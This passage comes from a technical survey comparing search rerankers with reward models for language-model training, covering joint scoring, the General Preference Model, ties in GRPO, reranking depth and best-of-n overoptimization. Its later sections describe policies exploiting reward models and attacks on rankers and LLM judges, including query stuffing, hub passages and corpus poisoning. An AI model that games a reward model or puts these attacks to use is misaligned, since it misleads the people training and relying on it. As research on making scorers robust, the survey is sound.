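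| Average | 64.8 | 54.0 | 65.1 | 63.0 |

Joint scoring beats single scoring by 7 to 11 points on both best-of-four tests, whichever base model it uses. On pairs, the better method depends on the base model. With Qwen3-VL, single scoring does better on three of the four tests.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. The single scorer built on Molmo2 seems to have trained badly, because the original Molmo2 model averaged 59.7% when prompted as a judge, well above the trained scorer's 54.0%. For Qwen3-VL, the comparison was supposed to use a subset of 73,000 examples, but five of the six joint scores are identical to those of a model trained on all 436,000. The joint scorer may therefore have had more training data.

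With four outputs, joint scoring was up to 3.9 times faster on video and used up to 4.0 times fewer FLOPs. On images, it was about twice as fast. But the single scorer processed the same video or image again for each output. If it computed the shared prompt only once, joint scoring would use more compute than the single scorer, because each output's tokens also attend to the earlier outputs. For 16 outputs of 1,000 tokens each and the 8-billion-parameter reward model from the earlier example, joint scoring would use about a quarter more compute.

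Yang and colleagues also trained Molmo2 policies with GRPO on groups of four outputs. GPT-4 graded the results on three tests of open-ended answers.

| Test | Before training | Joint rewards | Single rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision, win rate | 54.6 | 60.2 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 92.4 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| MMHal, 0 to 6 | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.17 |

The joint rewards led to a better policy on all three tests. The single-reward column shows the most stable of four runs. In one of the other three runs, the policy ended up answering every question with repeated exclamation marks.

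The joint run used a higher learning rate than any of the four single runs. It also updated the whole language model, while the best single run updated only a small set of added weights. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of joint scoring from the effects of the training settings and a possibly weak single scorer.

Generative judges can also pick the best of four outputs in one call instead of making six pairwise comparisons. On MR²Bench-Image, GPT-5 scored 87.5% with one call and 87.1% with six. Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 60.8% to 67.5% with the single call, but InternVL3-78B fell from 65.0% to 52.1%. R1-Reward, a reward model designed for pairs, fell from 58.8% to 40.0%. Developers can therefore avoid most of the calls with some judges, but they need to test each judge on groups of the size they plan to use.

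### A vector for each output

The General Preference Model compares outputs without putting them in the same input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, process each output together with its prompt, as a standard reward model does, but produce a short vector instead of a single score. In two dimensions, output i has the vector (a_i, b_i), and its preference score over output j is

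s(i, j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j

The probability that output i beats output j is σ(s(i, j)). Swapping the outputs changes only the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry. So if i beats j with probability 0.7, j beats i with probability 0.3, whichever is listed first.

This formula can represent preferences that go in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Place rock at (1, 0), scissors at (−0.5, 0.87) and paper at (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart on a circle. The scores are

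- rock over scissors: 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- scissors over paper: (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- paper over rock: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, each with probability σ(0.87) ≈ 0.70. Multiplying the scores by 5 would raise this to 0.99, and the full model learns such weights from the prompt. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle, because each option would need a higher score than the one it beats. It can get at most two of the three comparisons right.

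Preferences pooled from several people can form a circle even if each person is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three outputs, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The General Preference Model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when every output's vector is (r, 1), because the formula then gives r_i − r_j. For more complex preferences, it uses longer vectors and adds up the products from several pairs of entries. With enough dimensions, it can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences among K outputs.

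To compare every pair among 16 outputs, the General Preference Model needs 16 encodings, followed by 120 products that take almost no compute. A pairwise model would need 120 calls, or 240 with both orders. The General Preference Model encodes each output together with the prompt, like a cross-encoder, but separately from the other outputs, like a bi-encoder. It can check "407" against the question, so it avoids the main problem of encoding the prompt separately. But it can't use the other output's "408" when it encodes "407".

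Zhang and colleagues tested the model on circular preferences constructed from an existing dataset. It predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got 50% to 63%. On RewardBench, the best version raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Each RewardBench item compares only two responses and so can't contain a circle, which means the improvement there probably has some other cause, such as the vectors being easier to train.

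The training results are less favorable. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B policies with both kinds of reward model, using two algorithms that compare a policy's outputs with each other, the existing SPPO and their own GPO. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds. The length-corrected rates adjust for the evaluator's tendency to favor longer answers.

| Reward model size and algorithm | Bradley-Terry, raw | General Preference, raw | Bradley-Terry, corrected | General Preference, corrected | Difference in output length |
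|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 36.1 | +17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 37.7 | +20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 39.5 | +22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 | +65% |

Policies trained with the General Preference Model have higher raw win rates but also produce longer outputs, and they do worse in all four comparisons after the length correction. The model's higher RewardBench accuracy did not make it a better reward for training, at least by this measure.

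### Ties within a group

When two outputs receive the same reward, GRPO provides no training signal about which is better. Exact ties are rare with a standard reward model, because its scores can take almost any value, but common with generative judges that give true/false verdicts on a short list of criteria.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight outputs, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are tied. The six tied outputs each get an advantage of about 0.47, so the update encourages the best and the worst of the six equally. If all eight outputs had the same reward, the group would provide no signal.

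They trained two small policies on medical and science questions. The judge checked one output at a time and either gave a true/false verdict on each criterion or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and led to higher test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. The gains averaged only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

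Ratings helped even though, with GPT-OSS-20B, they matched labels from three stronger models less often than true/false verdicts did. The finer scores seem to have been useful enough to make up for some additional errors. In reranking, Cai and colleagues similarly found that a reasoning model's nDCG@10 on BRIGHT rose from 20.8 to 23.2 when it scored documents from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. After reasoning, its yes/no probabilities had clustered near 0 and 1, which made the documents hard to rank.

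Comparing outputs directly, as RRC does, can also break ties. In the example with eight outputs, a pairwise judge could rank the six tied outputs with 15 comparisons. But if the six outputs really are equally good, ranking them only adds noise, and GRPO can turn that noise into large updates.

Asking for more verdicts in one call can also create ties. When Zhang and colleagues had the judge check all the criteria for an output at once, the share of tied pairs rose in seven of eight settings, and test scores were higher in only six of 16 comparisons. They did not test calls with several outputs, so it is unclear whether those have the same problem.

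### Rewards that depend on the other outputs

Under GRPO, an output's advantage always depends on its group, but a pointwise reward model ranks any two outputs the same way in every group. With comparative scoring, the ranking of two outputs can change from one group to another. For instance, the General Preference Model can reward each output with its average preference score over the whole group, counting the output's comparison with itself as 0. The table shows these averages for two groups of four outputs, using the rock-paper-scissors vectors.

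| Group | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rock, 1 paper, 2 scissors | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 2 rocks, 1 paper, 1 scissors | 0 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

Rock gets a higher reward than paper in the first group and a lower one in the second. A policy that often produces scissors will learn to produce rock, and once rock is common, paper will earn the most, so the policy may keep cycling through the three. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed this averaging, prove under idealized conditions that the average of all the policies from training approaches one that no other policy beats on average. In this example, that policy produces all three equally often.

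When rewards depend on the group, developers also can't reuse an output's score in a new group, and a rising average reward doesn't necessarily mean that outputs are improving. Yang and colleagues cite their joint scorer's steadily rising reward as a sign of stable training, but GPT-4's grades are better evidence because the joint scorer's scores, like Bradley-Terry scores, have no fixed level.

One alternative is to compare every output with the same reference output. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) have a language model generate a reference answer to the prompt. Their judge compares each output with this reference twice, once in each order, and the reward is the average probability that the output is better. If the judge gives an output an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the reward is 0.7. This takes 2K comparisons for K outputs, or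 32 for a group of 16, and each output's reward doesn't depend on the rest of the group. However, two outputs that are much better than the reference will both score close to 1, which leaves little difference for GRPO to learn from.

### Sensitivity to order

Averaging both orders is necessary because pairwise judges often favor the output in a particular position. Training on pairs in random order reduces this bias, but Zhang and colleagues note that the judgments still depend heavily on order. The one-pass scorer also trains on shuffled outputs, but Yang and colleagues don't report testing whether its scores change with the order. They probably do, because later outputs can attend to earlier ones but not vice versa. Two identical outputs in one group could therefore get different scores, and GRPO would treat one as better than the other.

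If developers also shuffle the outputs during GRPO, the policy can't control an output's position, so the reward model's bias toward one position should mostly add noise. Scoring each group in several orders and averaging the scores would reduce that noise, but four orders would take four times as much compute. The Set-Encoder avoids the problem in a single pass by putting each candidate in its own sequence and using the same position numbers for every candidate. Developers could do something similar with a causal reward model by placing an interaction token after each output and letting a final scoring token attend to all the interaction tokens.

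## How many candidates to score, and in how many stages

A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain the right one, but it also creates more chances for scoring mistakes. Search engineers face this trade-off when they decide how many documents to pass from the retriever to the reranker, as do language model developers when they choose n in best-of-n. In both cases, quality can rise at first and then fall as the pool grows.

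### Reranking thousands of documents

Search researchers typically rerank 100 or 1,000 documents. In *Drowning in Documents*, Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) reranked up to 5,000. They tested two open cross-encoders, from Jina and BAAI, and three closed rerankers from Cohere and Voyage AI that blog posts describe as cross-encoders. BM25 or an embedding model from Voyage AI or OpenAI supplied the candidates. Five of the eight datasets were academic, with tasks such as checking scientific claims. The other three were business datasets of financial filings, manufacturing documents and software documentation. To limit costs, the team kept each collection to at most about 10,000 documents and cut each document to 512 tokens.

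The measure was recall@10, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten. Reranking only ten documents can't change it, because the same ten stay on top. The table shows the average on the three business datasets with Voyage's embedding model as the retriever, which scored 0.788 without reranking.

| Reranker | 100 documents | 1,000 documents | 5,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage rerank-1 | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.694 |
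| Voyage rerank-lite-1 | 0.808 | 0.745 | 0.673 |
| Cohere rerank v3 | 0.803 | 0.786 | 0.784 |
| BGE reranker v2 (BAAI) | 0.776 | 0.750 | 0.739 |
| Perfect reranker | 0.940 | 0.990 | 1.000 |

Three of the four rerankers improve on the embedding model's ranking when they score 100 documents, but all four make it worse when they score 5,000. Voyage rerank-1 has the steepest drop, which may be exaggerated because much of it comes from the financial dataset, where its score fell from 0.717 to 0.493. It scored about 0.68 on that dataset when BM25 or OpenAI's embedding model supplied the 5,000 documents. With OpenAI's model as the retriever, the reranker's average over the three datasets still fell from 0.845 at 100 documents to 0.770 at 5,000, which is below the 0.825 average without reranking.

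One biology dataset distorts the average for the academic datasets, where most rerankers seem to do harm even with 100 documents. Without it, Voyage rerank-1 follows the familiar pattern: its score rises from 0.386 at ten documents to 0.429 at 100, then falls to 0.375 at 1,000 and 0.289 at 5,000.

Reranking more documents kept helping when the retriever was BM25, which missed many relevant documents on the business datasets. On those datasets, Voyage rerank-1's score rose from 0.514 to 0.699, then to 0.778 and 0.796. But reranking 100 documents from the embedding model still gave a better result than reranking 5,000 from BM25.

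Some of the mistakes were strange. For a query claiming that few Gabonese children with a rare syndrome had high blood lactate, Cohere's reranker ranked a garbled document fourth. The document began with a mouse model of cancer and went on to describe a dishwashing machine, and OpenAI's embedding model had ranked it 4,616th. The reranker also moved the relevant paper, on malaria in Gabonese children, from sixth to 34th. Jacob and colleagues chose such examples from queries where recall had dropped, so the examples don't show how common these mistakes are.

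GPT-4o-mini, used as a listwise reranker with a sliding window, was more accurate than the cross-encoders and more robust when reranking up to 1,000 documents. It is a much more general model, so the advantage may not come from comparing documents with one another. The 2024 version of Jacob and colleagues' paper described the drop in recall as precipitous, while the 2025 revision describes initial gains followed by a gradual decline that can end in lower quality.

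### Newer results on reranking depth

Several studies from 2026 found that scoring more documents helped, but they tested only up to 50 or 100. In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about the candidates before reranking them. Its nDCG@10 rose with every increase in depth, from about 33 with ten documents to 40 with 100.

*Rerank Before You Reason* (Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, 2026) found larger gains on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. The embedding model alone had an nDCG@5 of 19.7. Reranking its top 10, 20 and 50 documents as a list with the language model gpt-oss-120b raised the score to 29.8, 36.6 and 46.1. The embedding model had placed only a fifth of the relevant documents in its top ten, so reranking more documents could help a lot.

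Other papers found that scoring more documents sometimes made little difference. *RidgeRank* (2026) tested rerankers on scanned pages and other visual documents. The small Qwen3 reranker scored between 60.3 and 62.6 at every depth from 5 to 100 documents, close to the retriever's score of 60.9 without reranking. One version of RidgeRank itself rose from 63.7 to 70.2, while another peaked at 71.1 with 20 documents and then stayed about level. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), going from 50 to 100 documents roughly doubled the scoring work but added only eight known relevant query-document pairs. Any effect on ranking quality was too small to distinguish from zero.

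These results are consistent with *Drowning in Documents*, where most of the damage came after the first 100 documents. They suggest that the best depth depends on how much the retriever misses and how reliable the reranker is. This also fits the BEIR results from Rosa and colleagues, where reranking helped with the largest cross-encoder but not the smallest.

### Overoptimization under best-of-n

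*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on choosing among too many outputs. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the experiment used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences. It then optimized outputs against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

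To compare different amounts of optimization, they used KL divergence, which measures how far the selected outputs have moved from what the policy normally produces. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from the ranks of the outputs. Let u be the share of the policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. For a random output, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of an output at u by n·u^(n−1). KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen outputs. Since log u averages −1/n among them, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

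For n = 16, this gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835. For n = 1,000, it gives only 5.91, so best-of-n moves away from the policy slowly. With d as the square root of KL, the gold score followed these curves, measured from its starting value:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain is 0.90 at n = 16, peaks at 1.00 around n = 148, and falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.38 at a million, so a developer who stops at 16 gets most of the benefit and avoids the decline.

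Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n can. A forum summary of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same amount of optimization, so the two methods can carry different risks at the same KL. Adding a KL penalty also didn't improve the gold score at a given KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with half the prediction error of a simpler quadratic curve. The paper used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold model.

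The decline also occurs outside this artificial setting. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows accuracy on grade-school math problems rising and then falling as n grows.

### When a larger pool makes the choice worse

Jacob and colleagues compare their results to best-of-n, because every additional candidate is another chance for the scorer to badly overrate something. But ordinary scoring errors aren't enough to make the selected output worse as n grows. Suppose each output has a true quality q and the scorer adds an error e, so the score is q + e, where q and e are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of a high score is then quality and half is error. The best-scoring of 100 outputs has an expected score of about 3.5 and an expected quality of about 1.8. The score overstates the winner's quality on average, but the expected quality still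 rises with n.

Rare but extreme errors change this. Suppose one output in 1,000 instead gets a random score between 20 and 100, whatever its quality. If the pool contains any such outputs, one of them wins, and the winner's average quality is 0. The table shows the expected quality of the winner, in standard deviations.

| Outputs | Perfect scorer | Normal errors | Rare extreme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
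| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

A pool of 100 outputs has a 10% chance of containing an extreme error, and a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A test on a few hundred pairs could easily miss a flaw this rare.

A decline can also happen without extreme errors if the scorer is less consistent on bad outputs than on good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for problems with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

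n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4, n* is about 23. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000. So a small change in spread can determine whether the decline matters in practice.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a math or programming problem. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As n grew, best-of-n accuracy sometimes rose slowly, sometimes leveled off and sometimes fell, while the chance that at least one answer was correct kept rising.

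Their analysis also shows a limit of pairwise accuracy. Going from one output to two helps exactly when a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one more than half the time. At large n, the result depends on the highest scores that wrong answers can get, and typical pairs provide little information about those scores.

In best-of-n, all outputs come from the same distribution, so the thousandth is as likely to be the best as the first. Search is different because documents further down the retriever's list are worse on average, and the thousandth is probably irrelevant. In the business datasets above, going from 100 to 5,000 documents could have raised recall by at most 0.06, but it added 4,900 documents that the reranker could score wrongly.

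Even normally distributed errors can therefore make search results worse as the reranker scores more candidates. Suppose one document is relevant and has a quality of 3, all others have a quality of 0, and the reranker's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The relevant document comes first 90% of the time among ten candidates, 68% among 100 and 41% among 1,000. Worse results don't by themselves show that a reranker makes extreme errors, although the dishwashing machine suggests that rerankers make those too. Part of the problem is that the final score ignores the retriever's score. If it included both, a document that the retriever ranked 4,616th would be less likely to reach the top.

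### Choosing a different number for each query

Some queries need many more candidates than others. Huo, Ganguly and colleagues studied this in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth* (2026), using 1,000 MS MARCO queries and up to 1,000 documents per query. GPT-4o-mini graded the relevance of the results because there were too many for people to grade. Deeper reranking generally helped with a query about who sings a particular song but gave no consistent benefit for one about where a county fair takes place.

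With BM25 as the retriever, stopping at the best depth for each query would improve results by more than 7% with a fifth of the reranking. With SPLADE, a stronger retriever, the best depth averaged only about 20. But this calculation uses the grades to pick each query's depth, so some of the 7% may be due to chance in the grades.

Predicting the best depth in advance was much harder. Huo and colleagues tried 11 standard measures of how well a search has gone, and the best one cut the average depth to 511 without losing quality. Having GPT-4o-mini grade the retriever's top results cut the average to 331. The grading replaces about 670 cross-encoder runs with a few calls to a language model, so whether it saves money depends on the price of each.

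For best-of-n, Yano and colleagues propose a similar rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 outputs, the rule fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assumes the higher-scoring curve represents correct answers. If the lower-scoring curve is wider, the rule estimates n* and stops once the number of outputs exceeds it.

The experiments tested early stopping with a reward model that was especially prone to the decline in accuracy at large n. On the datasets where accuracy fell, early stopping gave higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-n and needed far fewer outputs. Where accuracy kept rising, it brought no improvement. Early stopping reduces generation and scoring, but it has to generate outputs in sequence, or at least in batches, whereas ordinary best-of-n can generate them all at once. It could also fail if wrong answers score higher on average,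 because it would treat them as correct.

Another option is to keep n fixed but not always choose the highest-scoring output. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-n, which picks an output at random but favors high scores, with a temperature setting that controls how strongly. If the scorer greatly overrates an output, that output would still usually be picked because its score is so far above the rest, so this method seems better suited to moderate scoring errors.

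### Training on the scorer's current mistakes

A scorer can also learn to handle larger pools. Search researchers train rerankers with negatives, which are documents that should score below the relevant one. Random documents are usually easy negatives. Hard negatives look relevant but aren't, and researchers usually find them by taking a retriever's high-ranking documents that have no relevance label. For example, *State Space Models are Strong Text Rerankers* (2024) pairs each relevant document with seven negatives drawn from BM25's top 100.

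As a retriever improves, its old hard negatives become easy. ANCE, a 2020 method by Xiong and colleagues, therefore searches the collection again during training and takes new negatives from the current model's top results. On MS MARCO, some unlabeled documents are relevant, so this method can mistakenly use them as negatives.

Hard negatives may also help explain why rerankers fail on large pools. Jacob and colleagues suspect that rerankers train on too few negatives, and mostly ones a retriever has already filtered. They cite a project whose embedding model trained with 16,384 random negatives at a time, while its reranker trained with four. A reranker that has only learned to tell plausible documents apart may never have learned to reject clearly irrelevant ones. Jacob and colleagues didn't train a reranker to test this. If they are right, the remedy is to train on a mix of hard and random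 negatives.

Reward models usually train on hard negatives, because the chosen and rejected outputs answer the same prompt. (LARPO similarly draws low-ranked outputs from the current policy.) But a reward model's training outputs become outdated as the policy changes. Iterated RLHF is the counterpart of ANCE. Developers collect new preferences on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, and then train the policy again.

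In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human annotators. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Each round added preferences for 1,000 instructions, then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps.

The reward models became more robust from round to round, and the policies' gold scores rose. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setting. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked far better than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample from every round.

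This fits the suspicion about rerankers. A reward model trained only on the latest outputs may become worse at rejecting the kinds that earlier policies produced. If all the comparisons are kept, the fourth reward model trains on 4,000 instead of 1,000, which is manageable for a small model.

The policy's starting point mattered too. Restarting from the original policy in each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with an updated reward model.

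The experiment used small models and a gold model whose judgments are always consistent, so results with real annotators may differ. Fresh data also takes more labeling work in RLHF than in search, because someone has to decide which of two new policy outputs is better, while ANCE can treat unlabeled documents as negatives.

### A cheap stage before an expensive one

Besides saving computation, a first stage filters out candidates that the more compute-intensive scorer might misjudge. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin measured both compute use and accuracy for agents that search repeatedly while answering a question. The agent received five documents after each search. These were the embedding model's top five when there was no reranking, and five chosen by gpt-oss-120b from the top 50 when there was. gpt-oss-120b was also the agent, with medium or high reasoning effort.

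| Agent's reasoning effort | Documents reranked | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | none | 40.4% | 9.0 |
| Medium | 50 | 58.0% | 60.0 |
| High | none | 51.2% | 184.7 |
| High | 50 | 63.4% | 150.7 |

An agent with medium effort and reranking answered more questions correctly than one with high effort and no reranking, in a third of the time. At high effort, reranking made the agent faster, partly because the agent needed fewer searches. The reranker ran on separate GPUs, so the times understate its hardware use. Each setting had only one run.

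A much smaller reranker provided most of the benefit. For an agent built on gpt-oss-20b with high effort, accuracy rose from 41.4% without reranking to 56.0% when the same model reranked 50 documents as a list. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 cross-encoder achieved 79% of that gain, raising accuracy to 52.9%. It used about a third as much compute per token and read each document once, while the listwise reranker read each one about 1.6 times because it used a sliding window.

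A reward system can use two stages in the same way, with a small reward model scoring every output and a strong judge rechecking some of them. In the example with rare extreme errors, picking from 1,000 outputs with the small reward model alone gives an expected quality of 0.8. If the reward model instead passes its top ten to a judge that makes no mistakes, the expected quality rises to about 3.0. Scoring all 1,000 outputs perfectly would give 3.2. Real judges make mistakes, but the two-stage system fails only if the judge overrates the same output as the reward model.

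Developers could also send the judge only the outputs the reward model is uncertain about, for example because several reward models disagree. In the rubric experiment by Xie and colleagues, having the small probe score everything and the generative judge recheck 20% of the outputs would have taken about 7.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 for the judge alone. But an output with an extreme error can receive a high score from every reward model, especially if they learned from the same data. For best-of-n, rechecking the top outputs is safer because overrated outputs tend to be among them.

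GRPO makes staged scoring harder because every output in the group needs a reward. If the judge rescored only the top four of 16 outputs, the group would mix scores from two scales, and a difference between the scales could look like a difference in quality. Developers would first have to convert the judge's scores to the first-stage scorer's scale. They could fit that conversion on outputs that both the judge and the first-stage scorer have scored.

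Dropping weak outputs before they are finished saves compute on generation as well as scoring. With 16 outputs of 1,000 tokens each, stopping the worse half after 250 tokens reduces generation from 16,000 tokens to 10,000. However, the reward model has to score unfinished outputs, which may not have been in its training data. It could also drop a slow but careful solution in favor of one that starts confidently and ends with the wrong answer. In search, by contrast, the first stage can use the whole document.

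## Adversarial documents and policies that exploit the scorer

Some web pages are written mainly to rank highly, and search engines have to keep them out of the top results. A reward model has a similar problem with a policy trained to raise its scores. Evidence from search is mixed on whether cross-encoders are harder to fool than bi-encoders, even though a cross-encoder can compare a text with the query word by word. Reward models that read the prompt and output together, as a cross-encoder does, also have serious weaknesses.

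### Attacks on search rankers

The oldest attack puts the words of a query into an unrelated passage, often several times. Attackers also add irrelevant text, such as an advertisement, to a relevant passage, hoping that the passage keeps its rank. A more technical attack optimizes the passage directly, using the model's gradients to work out how each change would affect the score. Unlike the first two attacks, this requires access to the model's weights.

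In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested the two simpler attacks on five bi-encoders, four cross-encoders and two language model judges that rated relevance from 0 to 3. The queries came from two years of the TREC Deep Learning competition. The table shows how often a passage with text added at its start reached the top five or, for the judges, scored at least 2.

| Model | Design | Query added once to a random passage | Query added three times | Irrelevant sentence added to a relevant passage |
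|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | bi-encoder | 1.6% | 42.9% | 34.2% |
| BGE-large | bi-encoder | 1.4% | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| MiniLM | cross-encoder | 36.9% | 50.9% | 62.5% |
| MonoT5-base | cross-encoder | 26.6% | 61.2% | 57.3% |
| MonoT5-large | cross-encoder | 25.6% | 57.1% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | judge | 1.4% | 0.6% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | judge | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.9% |

The cross-encoders look much more vulnerable than the bi-encoders when the query appears once, but their test was easier for the attacker. A passage had to rank in the top five among MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages for the bi-encoders, but only among the 100 that BM25 had retrieved for the cross-encoders. A bi-encoder can also be more vulnerable than a cross-encoder, even with the harder test. When Tamber and Lin added the query three times to a string of random words, the string reached the top five in 74.6% of cases for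 BGE-base, a bi-encoder, and 48.0% for MiniLM, a cross-encoder.

A fairer comparison uses passages that each model already ranked fifth. Adding one copy of the query to the passage moved it to first place in 54.6% of cases with BGE-large, a bi-encoder, and 71.1% with MonoT5-large, a cross-encoder. The cross-encoder therefore seems at least as sensitive to added query words as the bi-encoder, which makes sense if search cross-encoders work largely by matching words.

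The judges almost never accepted an unrelated passage because of added query words, so a capable joint model can resist this attack. They were much worse at penalizing irrelevant sentences. GPT-4o's instructions allowed a 2 for an answer buried in extraneous text, so some of its high scores are defensible. But it gave the top score, meant for passages dedicated to the query, in 53.2% of cases, and in 55.7% with a second irrelevant sentence.

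Larger models weren't consistently more robust. BGE-large put fewer passages with added query words in its top five than BGE-base did, but more passages with an added irrelevant sentence. GPT-4o gave high scores to far more passages with an irrelevant sentence than the much smaller Llama model did. The content of the added sentence often made little difference. In a test with sentences of similar length, GPT-4o gave the top score to 63.1% of passages with a random sentence and 41.4% of passages with a potentially hateful one, but most of the bi-encoders and cross-encoders ranked the hateful versions at least as highly as the random ones.

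### Why one output can score well for many prompts

As with PickScore, any bi-encoder's average score for an output y over many prompts is f̄ · g(y), where f̄ is the average prompt vector and g(y) is the output's vector. If the prompt vectors point equally in all directions, f̄ is close to zero and no output can score well on average. If they share a component, an output whose vector points in the direction of that component scores well with many prompts.

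The size of the problem depends on how similar the prompt vectors are. Suppose they all have length 1 and the average dot product of two different prompts is c. For a large number of prompts,

|f̄|² = (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j f(x_i) · f(x_j) ≈ c

An output vector of length 1 that points along f̄ therefore has an average score of about √c, or 0.8 if c is 0.64.

A generic output can outscore a real answer. Suppose each prompt vector has a component of 0.8 in a shared direction and 0.6 in a direction of its own. An output vector that points exactly in the shared direction scores 0.8 with every prompt. A good answer might have a component of 0.5 in the shared direction and 0.6 in its prompt's own direction, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. The generic output scores higher than an answer like this for every prompt.

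A policy would tend to move in this direction because it uses the same weights for all prompts. The gradient of the score with respect to g(y) is f(x). Over a batch, the parts of these gradients that differ between prompts partly cancel, while the shared part adds up. But the policy can only produce text, and there may be no text whose vector points exactly along f̄.

In search research, a hub is a document that is close to many unrelated queries. Hubs arise naturally in spaces with many dimensions, but attackers can also create them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) reports that a hub appears in the top results for 20% to 50% or more of queries, compared with 2% to 5% for a normal document.

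Corpus poisoning exploits the same weakness. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) showed that adding a few optimized passages to a collection can make a bi-encoder return them for many queries. As *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) explains, the attacker optimizes the passages against a set of training queries but expects them to work on new ones too. The formula for the average score suggests that they do because new queries of the same kind have nearly the same average vector as the training queries. The 2023 attack even worked on queries about finance and queries from online forums, so some of the shared component may come from the encoder rather than the topic. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) does not need known target queries. One of its attacks starts from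 the most central documents in a collection, on the hypothesis that these affect many queries.

Subtracting f̄ from every prompt vector would make each output's average score zero. But an attacker could still target a narrower group of prompts, such as medical questions, whose vectors share something else. This may be why *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) found that defenses against natural hubs don't work against hubs aimed at a single concept. For a reward model, the subtraction could also remove a useful preference for clear writing.

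### Joint reward models have the same problem

A joint scorer can give the same output a high score for one prompt and a low score for another, and it usually does with ordinary outputs. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored each response with its own prompt and with four wrong ones. For five reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the right prompt gave the highest score for 88% to 99% of responses, compared with 20% by chance.

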